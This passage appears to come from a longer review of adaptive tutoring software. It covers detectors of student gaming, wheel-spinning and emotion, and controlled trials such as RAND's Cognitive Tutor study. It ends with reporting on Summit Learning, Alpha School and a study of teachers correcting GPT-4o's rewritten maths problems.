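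The extra words are weak evidence of extra thought, because some were the tutor's hints read aloud. The ten students may also have behaved unusually because they knew that someone was listening. Still, the recordings suggest that a gaming flag doesn't always mean the student has stopped thinking. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which features of the software, such as abstract hints and confusing toolbars, explained up to 56% of the variation in gaming, over five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics. If one lesson triggers most of the flags, rewriting its hints may help more than warning the students. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* reports that most of the remedies tested so far try to discourage gaming instead of improving learning.

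Gaming can also distort the learner model's estimates. A student who copies answers from hints may appear to have mastered a skill if the software counts those answers as correct, and one who guesses at random may appear to lack skills she has. Liu and colleagues altered 5%, 25% or 50% of the training data for three kinds of knowledge-tracing model to imitate different kinds of gaming, then tested the models on unaltered records. Simulated random guessing lowered the AUC by an average of 15.2%. Simulated hint abuse lowered it by 1.8% on the one dataset that included hints, and simulated systematic trial and error had almost no effect.

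The damage in this test reached students whose records were unaltered, because all students shared one model. But the simulated guessing was harsher than real guessing, since it turned right answers into wrong ones, and real guessers are sometimes right. The 15.2% is therefore better read as the effect of badly corrupted data than as a forecast for an ordinary class.

### Practice without progress

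A student who practises a skill again and again without mastering it is wheel-spinning. The original definition was ten problems on a skill without three right answers in a row. A later one applies when the learner model's predictions have stabilised and the student still hasn't reached mastery. *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared the two definitions on three sets of records from mathematics tutors. Of the cases that met at least one definition, only 14%, 22% and 42% met both.

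After a student's first four answers on a skill, the best detector found 81% of the cases that would meet the later definition, and 91% of its flags were correct. For the original definition, the figures were 64% and 77%. A much simpler detector that used only the percentage of correct answers did nearly as well in most comparisons, so hint requests and response times added little.

High scores are less impressive for wheel-spinning detectors than for gaming detectors, because both definitions of wheel-spinning depend on the recorded answers. The detector uses a student's first few graded answers to predict a label that the researchers calculated from those answers and later ones. If the system marks Dilan's decimals wrong because the answer key lists fractions, he would count as a wheel-spinner under the original definition after ten such problems.

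Kai, Heffernan and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Tree Modeling of Wheel-Spinning and Productive Persistence in Skill Builders*, used a better check, the one-question test that ASSISTments gives students some time after they finish a problem set to see whether they have retained the skill. They examined 8,948 cases in which a student had worked through at least ten problems. In 23% of them, the student eventually got three right in a row and then passed the delayed test. The researchers called this productive persistence and counted the rest as wheel-spinning.

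Behaviour during the first ten problems was a weak guide to which students were about to succeed and which were wheel-spinning, or stuck. The detector's AUC was 0.68, and it fell to 0.64 for students who were not in the training data. More than 75% of its flags were right even when it flagged every case, but only because 77% of the cases were wheel-spinning. A one-question test is also a rough measure, since a student can guess correctly or make a careless mistake. Counting problems attempted would give the same persistence score to a student who is about to succeed and one who is stuck.

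### Careless mistakes

A careless mistake is what Bayesian knowledge tracing calls a slip. The model uses an average slip probability, whereas a carelessness detector estimates the chance that one particular error was a slip. The first step of the update already gives a rough answer. With a slip probability of 0.10 and a guess probability of 0.20, a wrong answer from a student whose estimate was 0.90 has this chance of being a slip:

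0.90 × 0.10 / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.53

For Dilan, whose estimate was 0.40 in the earlier example, the chance that the mistake was careless was 0.08. The same mistake can look like carelessness from one student and ignorance from another because the system's earlier estimates for them differed. Detectors refine the estimate using behaviour such as response speed.

An observer can see a student clicking through hints but can't easily see that an error was careless, so Zambrano and colleagues could check their detector only against a learner model. If the estimate of Dilan's knowledge had reached 0.90 before the software rejected ".5", carelessness would have been calculated as the more likely explanation, even though the answer was correct.

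### Boredom, confusion and frustration

Detectors of emotion need labels from people. Botelho, Baker and Heffernan, in *Improving Sensor-Free Affect Detection Using Deep Learning*, used 7,663 classroom observations of 646 students working in ASSISTments. Trained observers watched one student at a time and recorded that student's apparent state over 20 seconds. Neural networks then learned to predict these labels from the log alone, and the researchers tested them on students they had held back. These are the results for one of the best networks:

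| State | Share of observations | AUC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | About 80% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Boredom | 12% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Frustration | 4% | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Confusion | 4% | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The AUC values are well above those of earlier detectors on the same platform, which averaged about 0.66. Botelho and colleagues considered those detectors too weak to guide lessons in real time. But AUC measures only how well the network ranks moments, and a tutor needs a yes-or-no answer before it can act. When the researchers applied a fixed cut-off, the network's agreement with the observers about confusion was barely better than chance. A separate cut-off for each state might work better.

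Observers can misjudge students, since a student staring at the screen may be concentrating or daydreaming. Asking students gives another check. D'Mello and Jensen describe a study in which 69,174 students on the platform Algebra Nation reported 18 mental states 133,966 times. Predictions from the previous five minutes of activity correlated with these reports at 0.25 on average, where 1 would be perfect, ranging from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness. Camera data can give more accurate predictions than activity logs, but in one classroom study the software could use students' faces only 65% of the time, and European Union law largely bans inferring students' emotions from biometric data.

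Knowing a student's likely mood also does little to improve predictions of her next answer. *DASKT* (2025) reports that adding an emotion detector's output to two knowledge-tracing models raised their AUC by 0.12% and 0.89%. The detector used the same kind of logs as the models, so its output added little new information. A different way of simulating emotions from the logs raised the AUC by about 2%.

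Tutors that respond to emotion have had mixed results. D’Mello and Jensen report an experiment in which 84 learners had two half-hour sessions with either an ordinary conversational tutor or a version that responded with encouragement to boredom, confusion and frustration. The responsive version helped learners with little prior knowledge, but only in the second session, and it was less effective for those who knew more. In a separate experiment with 72 learners, a physics tutor that responded to uncertainty in their voices produced slightly higher scores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

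### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that is right about most students can still be wrong about most of those it flags. In a hypothetical group of 100 students, 10 are disengaged. A detector with 80% sensitivity (the share of disengaged students it flags) and 85% specificity (the share of engaged students it correctly leaves unflagged) would flag 8 disengaged students and about 14 engaged ones.

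- It flags 8 of the 10 disengaged students and misses 2.
- It also flags 15% of the 90 engaged students, or 13.5 on average.

It therefore flags 21 or 22 students, of whom 8 are disengaged, so about 63% of the flags are false alarms. This percentage rises as the state being detected becomes rarer. If 4 students in 100 were disengaged, matching the share of confused moments in the ASSISTments observations, about 82% of the same detector's flags would be false alarms. If 30 were disengaged, about 30% would be.

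A second check before acting helps more if it uses different evidence from the first, such as asking the student. If two checks by the same detector made unrelated errors, about 8 students would be flagged twice, and 6 of them would be disengaged. But a student who habitually thinks for a long time before typing will probably be flagged both times.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. Offering a hint delays an engaged student by a few seconds, but substituting an easier problem takes away useful work. That would happen to 13 or 14 engaged students for every 8 disengaged students the change was meant to help. Some systems show the flag to a teacher instead, which adds a human check but takes up the teacher's time.

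### When the policy earns its reward from engagement

Some content policies use engagement as the goal. The policy tries different tasks, receives a numerical reward after each and gradually favours the tasks with the highest average reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and Dilan finishes 95% of bare equations and 50% of word problems. The average reward is then 0.95 for an equation and 0.50 for a word problem, so the software sends him equations.

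Now suppose that each equation he finishes adds 0.1 points to his score on a mixed test next month, and each word problem adds 1 point. The expected gain is 0.095 points from assigning an equation and 0.50 from assigning a word problem, so a policy rewarded for learning would choose the word problem instead. But the software can record within minutes whether he finished, while the test is weeks away, which makes completion the convenient reward even for a designer who cares about learning.

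Other engagement rewards have different flaws. A student who copies answers from hints completes many problems, so a completion reward can favour tasks that are easy to game. A wheel-spinning student spends a long time on the same skill and may keep coming back, which raises a reward based on minutes or return visits. Such a reward also gives no credit for teaching a skill quickly if the student then logs off.

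In an experiment with invented aliens, Bahg and colleagues found that pursuing clicks reduced learning, though the task was artificial. In their TOEIC study, Lyu and colleagues measured both engagement and accuracy in a real learning app, but they observed students without changing what the app rewarded. Their results show that persistence is a poor stand-in for accuracy, but not how much harm a policy would do if it were rewarded for persistence. A direct test would randomly assign students to a policy rewarded for engagement or one rewarded for learning, then give both groups the same delayed test.

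Engagement still matters, because a student who quits gets nothing more from the software. Mehrabi, Morphew and colleagues (2025), in *Making Evidence Actionable in Adaptive Learning*, treat attention as a limited budget instead of something to maximise. Their system assigns short videos under these rules:

1. At least one video must cover each skill the student lacks. If the library has none, the system reports the gap to the instructor.
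2. The total length and number of videos must stay within a limit for that student.
3. Each video's difficulty must suit the student's estimated ability.
4. The student must already have any prerequisite skills, or get videos on them too.

Among the sets of videos that satisfy the rules, the system prefers shorter ones with less repetition. In a physics course with 1,204 students, it assigned videos covering essentially every diagnosed gap within the time limit. This shows that the rules are workable, but whether students learned the skills would still have to be tested. Under rules like these, Dilan's software would have to include word problems, and could then choose the ones he was most likely to finish.

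## Trials of adaptive instruction

Adaptive software may narrow a student's path or misjudge her and still teach better than the alternative. Controlled trials test whether it teaches better by giving some students the software and others something else, then comparing their scores. Most use ordinary lessons as the comparison, so they can't separate the benefit of adapting from that of instant feedback or extra practice. A few avoid this problem by changing only how the software adapts.

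Researchers usually express the difference between two groups as an effect size in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. An effect of 0.2 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

### RAND's trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I

In 2007 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, received a government grant to test Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, the commercial successor to the Carnegie Mellon algebra tutor. It was a complete course, in which students were meant to spend two days a week on the software and three with a teacher and textbook. *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Sales and Pane, 2017) describes how the researchers grouped similar schools in each state into pairs or triples and randomly chose which would use the course. The others kept their existing algebra course. The trial covered 73 high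 schools and 74 middle schools, and each school took part for two years, with new students in the second.

| Schools | Effect in first year | Effect in second year |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | −0.10 ± 0.2 | 0.22 ± 0.2 |
| Middle schools | −0.03 ± 0.2 | 0.19 ± 0.3 |

Only the second-year result for high schools is clearly different from zero. The middle-school estimate is almost as large but less certain, possibly because the sample was smaller, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*. The US government's What Works Clearinghouse (2016) gave the high-school trial its highest rating for research quality.

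The second-year students were new to the course, so longer use of it can't explain why they did better. Their teachers' extra experience with the course may explain it, but the trial didn't test this. The trial also tested the textbook, lessons and software together, so 0.22 is the effect of the whole course.

The software's logs are further reason to doubt how much the prescribed path mattered. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, found that high-school students used the software less in the second year, when the benefit appeared. Median time fell by about 10 hours, to 24 hours, and the median number of problems fell from 309 to 228. But students saw slightly more topics, as the median number of units rose from 9 to 10. They also departed more often from the standard order, mainly because many schools had switched to customised versions of the curriculum. The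 share of sections that ended in mastery fell from 85% to 81%.

Students therefore didn't need to follow the designers' sequence closely for the course to work. This doesn't show that departing from the sequence caused the improvement, because schools chose their own curricula and their teachers had also gained a year's experience.

Teachers could override the software by moving a student to another section before the student had mastered the current one, but they did this in only 1% to 2% of sections. Students whom teachers moved at least once scored 0.15 standard deviations lower than similar classmates, but teachers didn't choose these students at random. In about 40% of cases, at least three-quarters of the class had already finished the section, so the teacher was often moving someone who had fallen behind. Israni and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured difference as important as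 the pretest score could explain much of the gap. The estimated effect also varied widely between classrooms, and in some it was positive.

### Comparisons with ordinary lessons

More recent school trials are mostly much smaller and shorter. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* (Létourneau, Deslandes Martineau and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 studies with 4,597 students in total. Half the studies lasted less than a week, so part of any benefit may come from the novelty of the software. Eight studies compared a tutoring system with ordinary teaching, and seven found a significant advantage for the software.

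Several of the positive results have weaknesses that would tend to favour the software:

- Cui and colleagues taught Pythagoras' theorem to 163 students over three days and found an effect of 0.68 for the Squirrel AI tutor. The main author was affiliated with the company that makes it.
- Nehring and colleagues followed 100 students in five schools from October to May. Those who used the ALEKS mathematics platform alongside lessons gained 13.6 points, while those with lessons alone lost 0.9. The test was ALEKS's own placement exam, and each school was entirely in one group, so differences between schools could explain some of the gap.
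- Ökördi and colleagues added short online sessions to arithmetic lessons in Hungarian primary schools. Pupils who completed more than half the sessions improved by a third of a standard deviation, twice as much as the control group. But the analysis kept only 810 of 2,187 pupils, partly because it excluded those who hadn't participated enough.

The exception was a study by Borchers and colleagues, in which 82 ninth-graders practised linear graphs both in a tutoring system and on paper. Average gains were 0.13 with the tutor and 0.15 on paper, although only the tutor gave hints and immediate feedback.

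These studies make it likely that adaptive software can teach school subjects at least as well as ordinary lessons, but they don't establish a typical effect size. Létourneau and colleagues didn't calculate one because the study designs varied too much. Zerkouk (2025) reviewed tutoring-system studies published since 2010, also found mixed results, and called for more rigorous experiments.

### The same lessons with and without adaptation

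If adaptation itself helps, an adaptive program should teach better than a similar one that doesn't adapt. Létourneau and colleagues describe five such comparisons. The effect sizes below are calculated from the averages and spreads in their review.

| Study | Students and length | What the comparison group used | Result for the adaptive group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingkavara and colleagues, electric circuits | 292, one month | Online study without personalised guidance | Larger gains (0.62) |
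| Uriarte-Portillo, geometry | 106, one 50-minute session | The same augmented-reality lessons without the tutor | Higher scores (0.42) |
| Jordan and colleagues, motion | 72, one class period | A tutor that broke down every step for everyone | No significant difference |
| Albacete and colleagues, physics | 73, four days | A non-adaptive version of the same tutor | No significant difference (−0.29), but faster learning |
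| Tang and colleagues, mathematics | 65, a winter holiday | Right-or-wrong feedback only | No significant difference on the final test |

The two clearly positive results came from adding a tutor to software that had none, so they combine the effect of guidance with the effect of adapting that guidance to the student. Tang's groups started 11 points apart, which makes their final scores hard to compare.

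The two physics studies come closest to testing adaptation alone, because both groups in each study used the same tutor, Rimac. In Jordan's study, the adaptive version split a step into smaller ones only when a student's prior knowledge suggested that she needed it. Students learned about as much from either version. In Albacete's study, students who used the adaptive version learned faster, which is a benefit if they use the saved time for something else.

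Neither study was large enough to rule out a useful difference in learning. A trial with 73 students has the customary 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least two-thirds of a standard deviation. Jordan's trial varied the help students got within a problem, but critics of narrow paths are more concerned with which problem comes next.

### A tutor redesigned from its logs

Better adaptation may also help students whose software already adapts. Huang and colleagues tested this by redesigning three units of Mathtutor, a mathematics tutoring system, in which students write algebraic expressions for real-world situations. Aleven, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *An Integrated Platform for Studying Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, describe the process:

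1. The researchers used old logs to find skills that students kept getting wrong and to divide the tutor's skill list more finely.
2. They wrote short tasks that practised the difficult skills by themselves, instead of as one step in a longer problem.
3. They gave the tutor a new rule for choosing problems, based on its estimates of which skills each student had mastered.

Researchers randomly assigned 129 high-school algebra students, within each class, to the old or redesigned version of a software tutor. The students used it for about 320 minutes over a month. Those with the redesigned tutor learned more, with an effect size of 0.31, and did less over-practice and under-practice.

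This result is the best evidence here that a more accurate content policy improves learning, since both groups had an adaptive tutor and the same amount of class time. It also suggests that students can benefit from concentrated practice if it focuses on what they find hard. However, the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the researchers changed three things at once, so the new tasks might have helped just as much in a fixed order.

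A second trial did not reproduce the gain. Lyu, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, applied the same process to four other Mathtutor units, chosen by topic and not because they looked easy to improve. In the logs, they found skills that the old version had missed. For example, it had treated reading a point between two labelled grid lines as no harder than reading one on a line, and subtracting a negative number as the same skill as subtracting a positive one.

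The researchers then recruited 123 students from five American middle schools. Each student used one version for three sessions of 20 to 25 minutes and then switched to the other, in random order. Among the 95 students with complete test scores, the average gain was 0.20 with the redesigned tutor and 0.21 with the original, where a perfect score is 1. The redesigned tutor also skipped steps students had already mastered, a feature that had worked in simulations, but it did not reliably reduce over-practice.

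The researchers estimated that students mastered 7.6 skills' worth of material with the redesigned version, compared with 6.0 with the original. The average mastery of each skill was about the same, so the difference came from students practising five additional skills. They also spent 23% more time actively working, although the lessons were equally long.

The test may have missed some of this benefit because it contained no questions on reading between grid lines, one of the skills the researchers had added. Practice was also short, and the average estimate of mastery stayed below 70% in both versions. The trial therefore shows that a redesign can broaden practice without lowering scores on the original skills, but it does not show how much students learned of the new ones.

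### Who picks the next problem

Critics argue that students who never choose their own tasks don't learn how to study. Long and Aleven tested a limited form of choice in two experiments, which Létourneau and colleagues summarise. Each experiment had four groups, based on whether students picked their next problem and whether they saw a display of their skills and progress.

In the first experiment, 98 eighth-graders used the tutor for three class periods. The four groups did equally well, but scores did not improve significantly. Long and Aleven suspected that the students already knew too much of the material. The second experiment gave 56 seventh-graders five periods on linear equations and tested a new progress display that encouraged reflection. Students who saw the display learned more, and it accounted for 7.8% of the variation in gains. The review reports no benefit or harm from choosing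 problems.

These results are weak evidence about whether choice helps. The second experiment had only 28 students who chose and 28 who didn't, so it could reliably detect only effects of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger. The choice was also narrow, because students could pick only from a level they hadn't yet completed.

In Ingkavara's trial, students with personalised guidance outperformed those who studied online without it. This is evidence against leaving students entirely alone, but it doesn't support making every decision for them, because guidance can be optional. To find out how much freedom is best, researchers would need to offer everyone the same tasks and advice, and vary only who makes the final decision.

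### Language-model tutors

Research on language-model tutors often uses "personalisation" to mean adapting help to the student rather than choosing the next task. *From Pilots to Practices* (Reihanian, Hou and Sun, 2025) reviews 32 studies of personalised computer science teaching at universities, published between 2023 and 2025. It groups them into tutoring, learning materials, feedback, assessment and code review. In most of the studies, the model adapts its help to the student's own code or errors, for example by giving a general hint first and a more specific one if the student is still stuck.

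Tools that withheld the full solution and gave hints in stages had better results than unrestricted chatbots. However, these findings are probably more favourable than those of the research as a whole, because Reihanian and colleagues excluded 27 of 59 eligible studies, including some with poor or null results that gave too little detail to explain the failure. They also identify long-term retention and effects on different groups of students as important gaps.

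Results like these can't show whether a language model should decide the order of a student's tasks. To test this, researchers would give every student the same tutor and hints, then randomly assign each student to a fixed or personalised task sequence. Otherwise, a benefit from clearer explanations could be mistaken for a benefit from better sequencing.

### Beyond the practised skills

A student can improve on the tutor's own problems without being able to use the skill elsewhere. In their comparison of a tutor with paper, Borchers and colleagues tested students in both formats. The average gain was 0.18 when the test format matched the practice format and 0.10 when it didn't. A trial that tests students only inside the software may therefore overstate its advantage over paper.

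The problem is greater when the test contains new kinds of question. In an earlier experiment, Long and Aleven gave 48 geometry students a diary for assessing their own skills and 47 others a diary of general questions. The self-assessment group did somewhat better on problems like those in the tutor (p = 0.052). On problems that required students to transfer what they had learned, the type of diary explained only 0.1% of the variation. *SKOPE-IT (Shareable Knowledge Objects as Portable Intelligent Tutors)* reports moderate but inconclusive evidence that adding tutoring conversations to ALEKS improved learning, and no support for the prediction that the benefit would transfer to general mathematical competence.

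RAND's trial is more convincing on this point because it used a commercial algebra exam that the tutor's developers hadn't written. It covered the subject more broadly than a set of practised problems would. But students took the exam at the end of the course, so it couldn't measure what they remembered a year later. Huang's and Lyu's trials tested students soon after practice ended, inside the tutoring platform but with hints and feedback turned off. Ökördi's trial included a test three months after the lessons, but the gain that Létourneau and colleagues report doesn't separate lasting learning from immediate improvement.

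None of these trials measured the narrowing that critics describe, which would require tracking the variety of students' tasks over months and then testing the topics they had missed. Lyu's count of skills comes closest, but it covers four short units, and both groups used adaptive software. The reported results also do not show whether students became better or worse at planning their own study. RAND surveyed students about their confidence and attitudes, but these do not measure how well students plan.

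### Harm inside an average gain

Misjudgement is even easier to miss, because it may affect only a few students. Suppose 95 of 100 students gain 0.25 standard deviations from a tutor, and the other five, whose correct answers it keeps rejecting, lose 0.30. The average gain is 0.22, the same as in RAND's second-year high schools. If the tutor had graded everyone correctly, the average would have been 0.25. RAND's margin of error was 0.2, far too wide to reveal a difference of 0.03.

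The Christensen Institute, an American think tank, drew the stronger conclusion from RAND's results that only some students had responded well to the software. An average can't show this, since an average gain of 0.2 could mean that everyone improved slightly or that some improved a lot while others lost ground. The institute's recommendation that researchers study the students and schools with unusually good or bad results was still sound.

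In a trial of another kind of tailoring, Walkington and Bernacki rewrote algebra problems to match the interests that 106 students had reported. Some students got "surface" versions, and others got "deep" versions that fitted the interest more closely. Among students who were very engaged with their interest, the deep versions led to more correct first attempts, with an effect of 0.39. Among less engaged students, the surface versions did better by 0.43. If the two kinds of student had been equally common, the average difference would have been almost zero, and closer tailoring would have seemed to make no difference.

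Researchers most often break down an average effect by students' prior attainment. Sales and Pane asked whether RAND's second-year benefit was smaller for high-school students who often failed to master sections. They couldn't directly identify similar students in the control schools, because nobody there had used the software, so they used pretest scores and background data to predict how often each control student would have mastered a section.

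The benefit was, if anything, larger for students who mastered fewer sections, who also tended to have lower pretest scores. The estimated effect was 0.083 lower for students at the 75th percentile in the tendency to master sections than for those at the 25th, with a plausible range from 0.212 lower to 0.045 higher. In a smaller trial of a writing tutor, Wijekumar and colleagues likewise thought that classes with weaker writing had benefited more, but the overall effect on writing quality was not significant.

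This is some reassurance that the algebra course didn't help strong students at the expense of weak ones. It is much less reassuring about misjudged students, because Sales and Pane relied on the software's record of who had mastered each section, and that record would be wrong for these students.

Before assigning students to groups, researchers could use a written pretest to identify those who, like Dilan, habitually give answers as decimals. They could then compare those who used the tutor with those who didn't, on a final test marked by people. The same approach would work for students who write in a second language. A trial would need enough students of each kind to analyse them separately, so one designed only to measure the average effect would usually be too small.

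## Reports and surveys from schools

A trial's average can hide what individual students experienced, but journalists have collected many accounts from such students, their parents and their teachers. An account backed by documents or several witnesses can establish that something went wrong and how it looked to the people there. Accounts, whether critical or favourable, can't establish how common an experience is, because reporters look for conflict and companies publicise their satisfied families. They also usually can't show that adaptation was the cause, since schools that adopt these systems often change their staffing and timetable too.

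### Summit Learning

Summit Learning is a teaching program built around an online platform. It grew out of a network of 11 charter schools in California and Washington, and Facebook lent engineers to help build the software. About 380 American schools used it in late 2018, according to Giving Compass. *Big Claims, Little Evidence, Lots of Money* (Boninger, Molnar and Saldaña, 2020) puts the program's philanthropic funding at almost $200 million.

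In November 2018, nearly 100 students walked out of the Secondary School for Journalism in Brooklyn to protest against the Summit Learning program, according to *Brooklyn Students Protest Use of Online Learning Platform Designed by Summit Learning* (Genota, 2018). One 14-year-old spent close to five hours a day on Summit classes in five subjects. "You have to teach yourself," he told the New York Post, as quoted in *Brooklyn High School Students Protest "Summit Learning"* (Picciano). A 17-year-old who helped organise the walkout said that students had talked to the principal repeatedly and parents had phoned the school, but nothing had changed.

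Kansas chose two rural school systems to pilot the program, with little data on whether it worked, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2019). Families there complained of health problems, a poor curriculum and weak privacy protection. Students in McPherson, one of the towns, won the right to opt out, according to *McPherson KS students join the rebellion vs Summit and depersonalized learning* (2019), a post by the campaign group Parent Coalition for Student Privacy.

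These complaints are mostly about long hours on screens and too little teaching. None is about the software misjudging what a student knew, and Nonprofit Quarterly describes the program as student-directed, so the protests are weak evidence about learning paths that software sets. They are better evidence about oversight. In Brooklyn, students and parents objected through the usual channels and felt that the school ignored them, while in McPherson students gained the option to leave the whole program.

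One walkout among 380 schools also doesn't show how many students were unhappy. Students elsewhere may have liked the program, or disliked it without press coverage. Boninger and colleagues found no convincing evidence that Summit delivered what it promised. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley later reviewed a Summit study and found problems with its survey methods, response rates and sample. She concluded that the study might be useful to Summit internally but had no implications for policy, according to Education Research Report (2022).

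### What Alpha School's software decides

Alpha School is a fast-growing chain of American private schools that charge up to $75,000 a year. Its platform, Timeback, assigns each student two hours of work a day at the student's current level, spread across a collection of educational apps (Piper, 2026, *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*). Students who miss their benchmarks work longer. All students spend the rest of the day in workshops on subjects such as public speaking and coding.

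Alpha calls the adults in its classrooms "guides". Its job advertisements say that a guide "won't grade papers or follow a curriculum", according to a CNN report by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, *What if I told you this school had no teachers?* Jennifer Gabler, a parent and former mathematics teacher, told CNN that guides don't teach academic subjects. When children are stuck, the guide encourages them to work it out, often with a YouTube link or a web search. Alpha says students can also see qualified specialists for reading, handwriting and "diverse learners".

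This division of labour removes one of the usual checks on misjudgement. A guide who marks no written work would learn that an app was rejecting Dilan's decimals only if Dilan mentioned it, and he may not know that his answers are correct.

### Complaints from Brownsville

The most detailed complaints concern Alpha's second school, which opened in Brownsville, Texas, in 2022. CNN saw documents and messages from the 2023–2024 school year in which about half a dozen families raised concerns about the teaching model and the stress of targets set by the software. At a town hall in 2023, parents described children, sometimes in tears, staying up late or logging extra hours to improve their numbers.

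Jessica Lopez withdrew her two daughters in 2024. Their records showed that they had met their academic targets, but she says that when they moved to a public school, she discovered they had fallen behind. If she is right, the software's record overstated what the girls could do elsewhere. They could also have seemed behind because the public school followed a different curriculum. Determining which explanation is correct would require the girls' test results from both schools.

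Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety. It told CNN that Brownsville had used a "confusing and ineffective" homeschool hybrid that was nothing like its current model, and that families left because the school no longer matched their preferences. Gabler's three children stayed at Brownsville and, she says, thrived. Her youngest made rapid progress in reading within four or five weeks and chose to do extra work at home. She thought improvements to the apps had reduced stress, but she still wanted a teacher who knew the material to step in when needed.

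The two mothers' accounts are compatible, because the same targets could motivate one child and distress another. They show that the model's effects varied within one school, but not how many children responded each way.

A second set of complaints concerns the lessons themselves. 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reports, citing former employees and leaked internal documents, that Alpha's AI generated faulty lessons that sometimes did "more harm than good". The outlet's reporter said in WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026) that some of the multiple-choice questions were illogical. Alpha told WBUR that it "strongly disputes" the report's claims, which it called inaccurate and misleading. The company's own documents are stronger evidence of faulty lessons than a parent's impression. But a faulty question harms students whether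 or not software chose it for them, so this is a failure of content more than of adaptation.

Alpha's control over access makes both praise and criticism harder to check. Two former guides told CNN that they had signed non-disclosure agreements, which Alpha says protect proprietary information. Texas Standard's *AI school offers challenge to public education* describes interviews with students, during which Alpha staff listened and did not object. Alpha later threatened to revoke parental permission to use the interviews, saying that parents and students were uncomfortable with questions about the model's merits.

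### What "twice as fast" means

Alpha advertises that its students learn twice as fast as their peers. Arshad (2026) reports in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* that 42% of students met this goal in both mathematics and reading, according to internal data that the New York Times obtained. About half of the students from kindergarten to eighth grade missed the mathematics goal, and about one in five missed the reading goal.

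Piper explains that Alpha sets the goal using MAP Growth, a standardised test that many American schools give several times a year. Each student's goal is twice the median gain among students of the same grade and starting score. If the median gain is 7 points, a student who gains 14 has achieved "2x growth". A student who gains 13 misses the goal, despite doing better than most comparable students. The 42% figure therefore shows that Alpha fell short of its advertising, but not that its students learned less than they would have elsewhere.

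The same measure can make small gains look very large. A ninth-grader who reads at the 90th percentile is expected to gain only 0.23 points from fall to spring. A gain of 2 points, which is well within random variation, is almost nine times that. If another student grows at the expected rate, the average of their two multiples is nearly five. One parent alleges that Alpha averages such multiples across a whole school to produce its headline figures. Alpha also offers students large prizes for doing well on the test, which could raise their scores without any extra learning.

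Students who started behind did worse. Of those at or below the national median in mathematics in the fall, 37% met the goal by winter. Alpha's data include no control group, so the lower figure could be due to badly chosen lessons, prizes that appeal less to struggling students, or some cause outside the school.

The Texas Tribune (2026), with the investigative newsroom ProPublica, checked Alpha leaders' statements to officials against state test results from two publicly funded schools that used Alpha's model.

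| School | What Alpha's leaders said | State test result |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona online charter school, English | 65% would be proficient after one year | 28% |
| Arizona online charter school, mathematics | 60% would be proficient after one year | 10% |
| Texas Preparatory School, Austin | The pass rate had risen to 50–60% | 21% reached the lowest passing level, up from 19% |

At the Austin school, the share of students working at grade level also fell from 10% to zero. The state was already considering closing the school because of low scores and failed audits, and closed it after the year with Alpha. The Arizona figures are preliminary. All these results contradict the company's statements, but neither school had a comparison group, so the results don't show how the same students would have done with ordinary teaching. Alpha didn't answer the reporters' questions about test scores.

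The strong results at Alpha's private campuses have the same weakness. Alpha gave CNN a report in which its students outperformed their peers nationally, but those peers mostly attend public schools. In Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the MAP system, says such scores may reflect who attends the school rather than what it does. Piper thinks children who suit the program probably do gain more than they would at a conventional school. But after trying the apps, she doubts they are the reason, and she attributes much of the appeal to a wealthy and ambitious peer group.

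More than 2,600 public school students in Texas and South Carolina now use the platform. Houston's school district is piloting it in two schools. The superintendent, Mike Miles, said students there spent more time on the apps than planned and had less time for other activities. He still supports using AI in the district, which makes his account of this drawback more persuasive than a critic's would be. The district could verify it from the apps' logs.

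### Minecraft and circles

A teacher who reviews each task before students see it can catch mistakes, but this takes time. *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (Aniefuna, November 2026) describes research at Southern Methodist University on teachers who used a chatbot to match mathematics problems to their students' interests. For a lesson on radius and diameter, the chatbot suggested Minecraft, which suited the students' interests but not the geometry, because the game's world consists of square blocks.

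The underlying study is Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* Seven middle-school teachers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to rewrite 143 problems from their usual curriculum, then assigned them to 521 seventh-graders. The chatbot had no learner model and received no data on individual students. Teachers told it what their classes liked or asked it to guess, so the study concerns tailoring problems to interests, not selecting tasks from behaviour data.

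Teachers often had to correct the problems the chatbot wrote. One problem had seventh-graders buying curtain rods, another involved half a coin, and in a third the driver broke the speed limit. One teacher rejected a scenario about an influencer with a public-relations problem, and the chatbot also produced one about tracking a person's weight. A log of right and wrong answers would not show any of these errors, because students can do the arithmetic correctly even when the story is absurd or unsuitable.

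The average problem took about four minutes and 3.9 prompts. At that rate, one new version of a ten-problem assignment takes 40 minutes. The researchers had hoped for four versions of each problem, which would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. They found this unworkable once the sessions began, and teachers made one or two versions instead, usually on broad themes such as food or sport.

Students often wanted something more specific than a broad interest such as music. One might want only Taylor Swift problems, while a classmate who also likes music can't stand them. The average rating for interest was 2.46 out of 5, and 243 written comments implied that a problem was uninteresting, while 163 implied that one was interesting. Since nobody rated the original problems, these scores don't show whether the rewriting helped. The study also didn't measure learning. Because the teachers were trained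 and paid, and two researchers were watching them, they may have checked more carefully than they would on their own.

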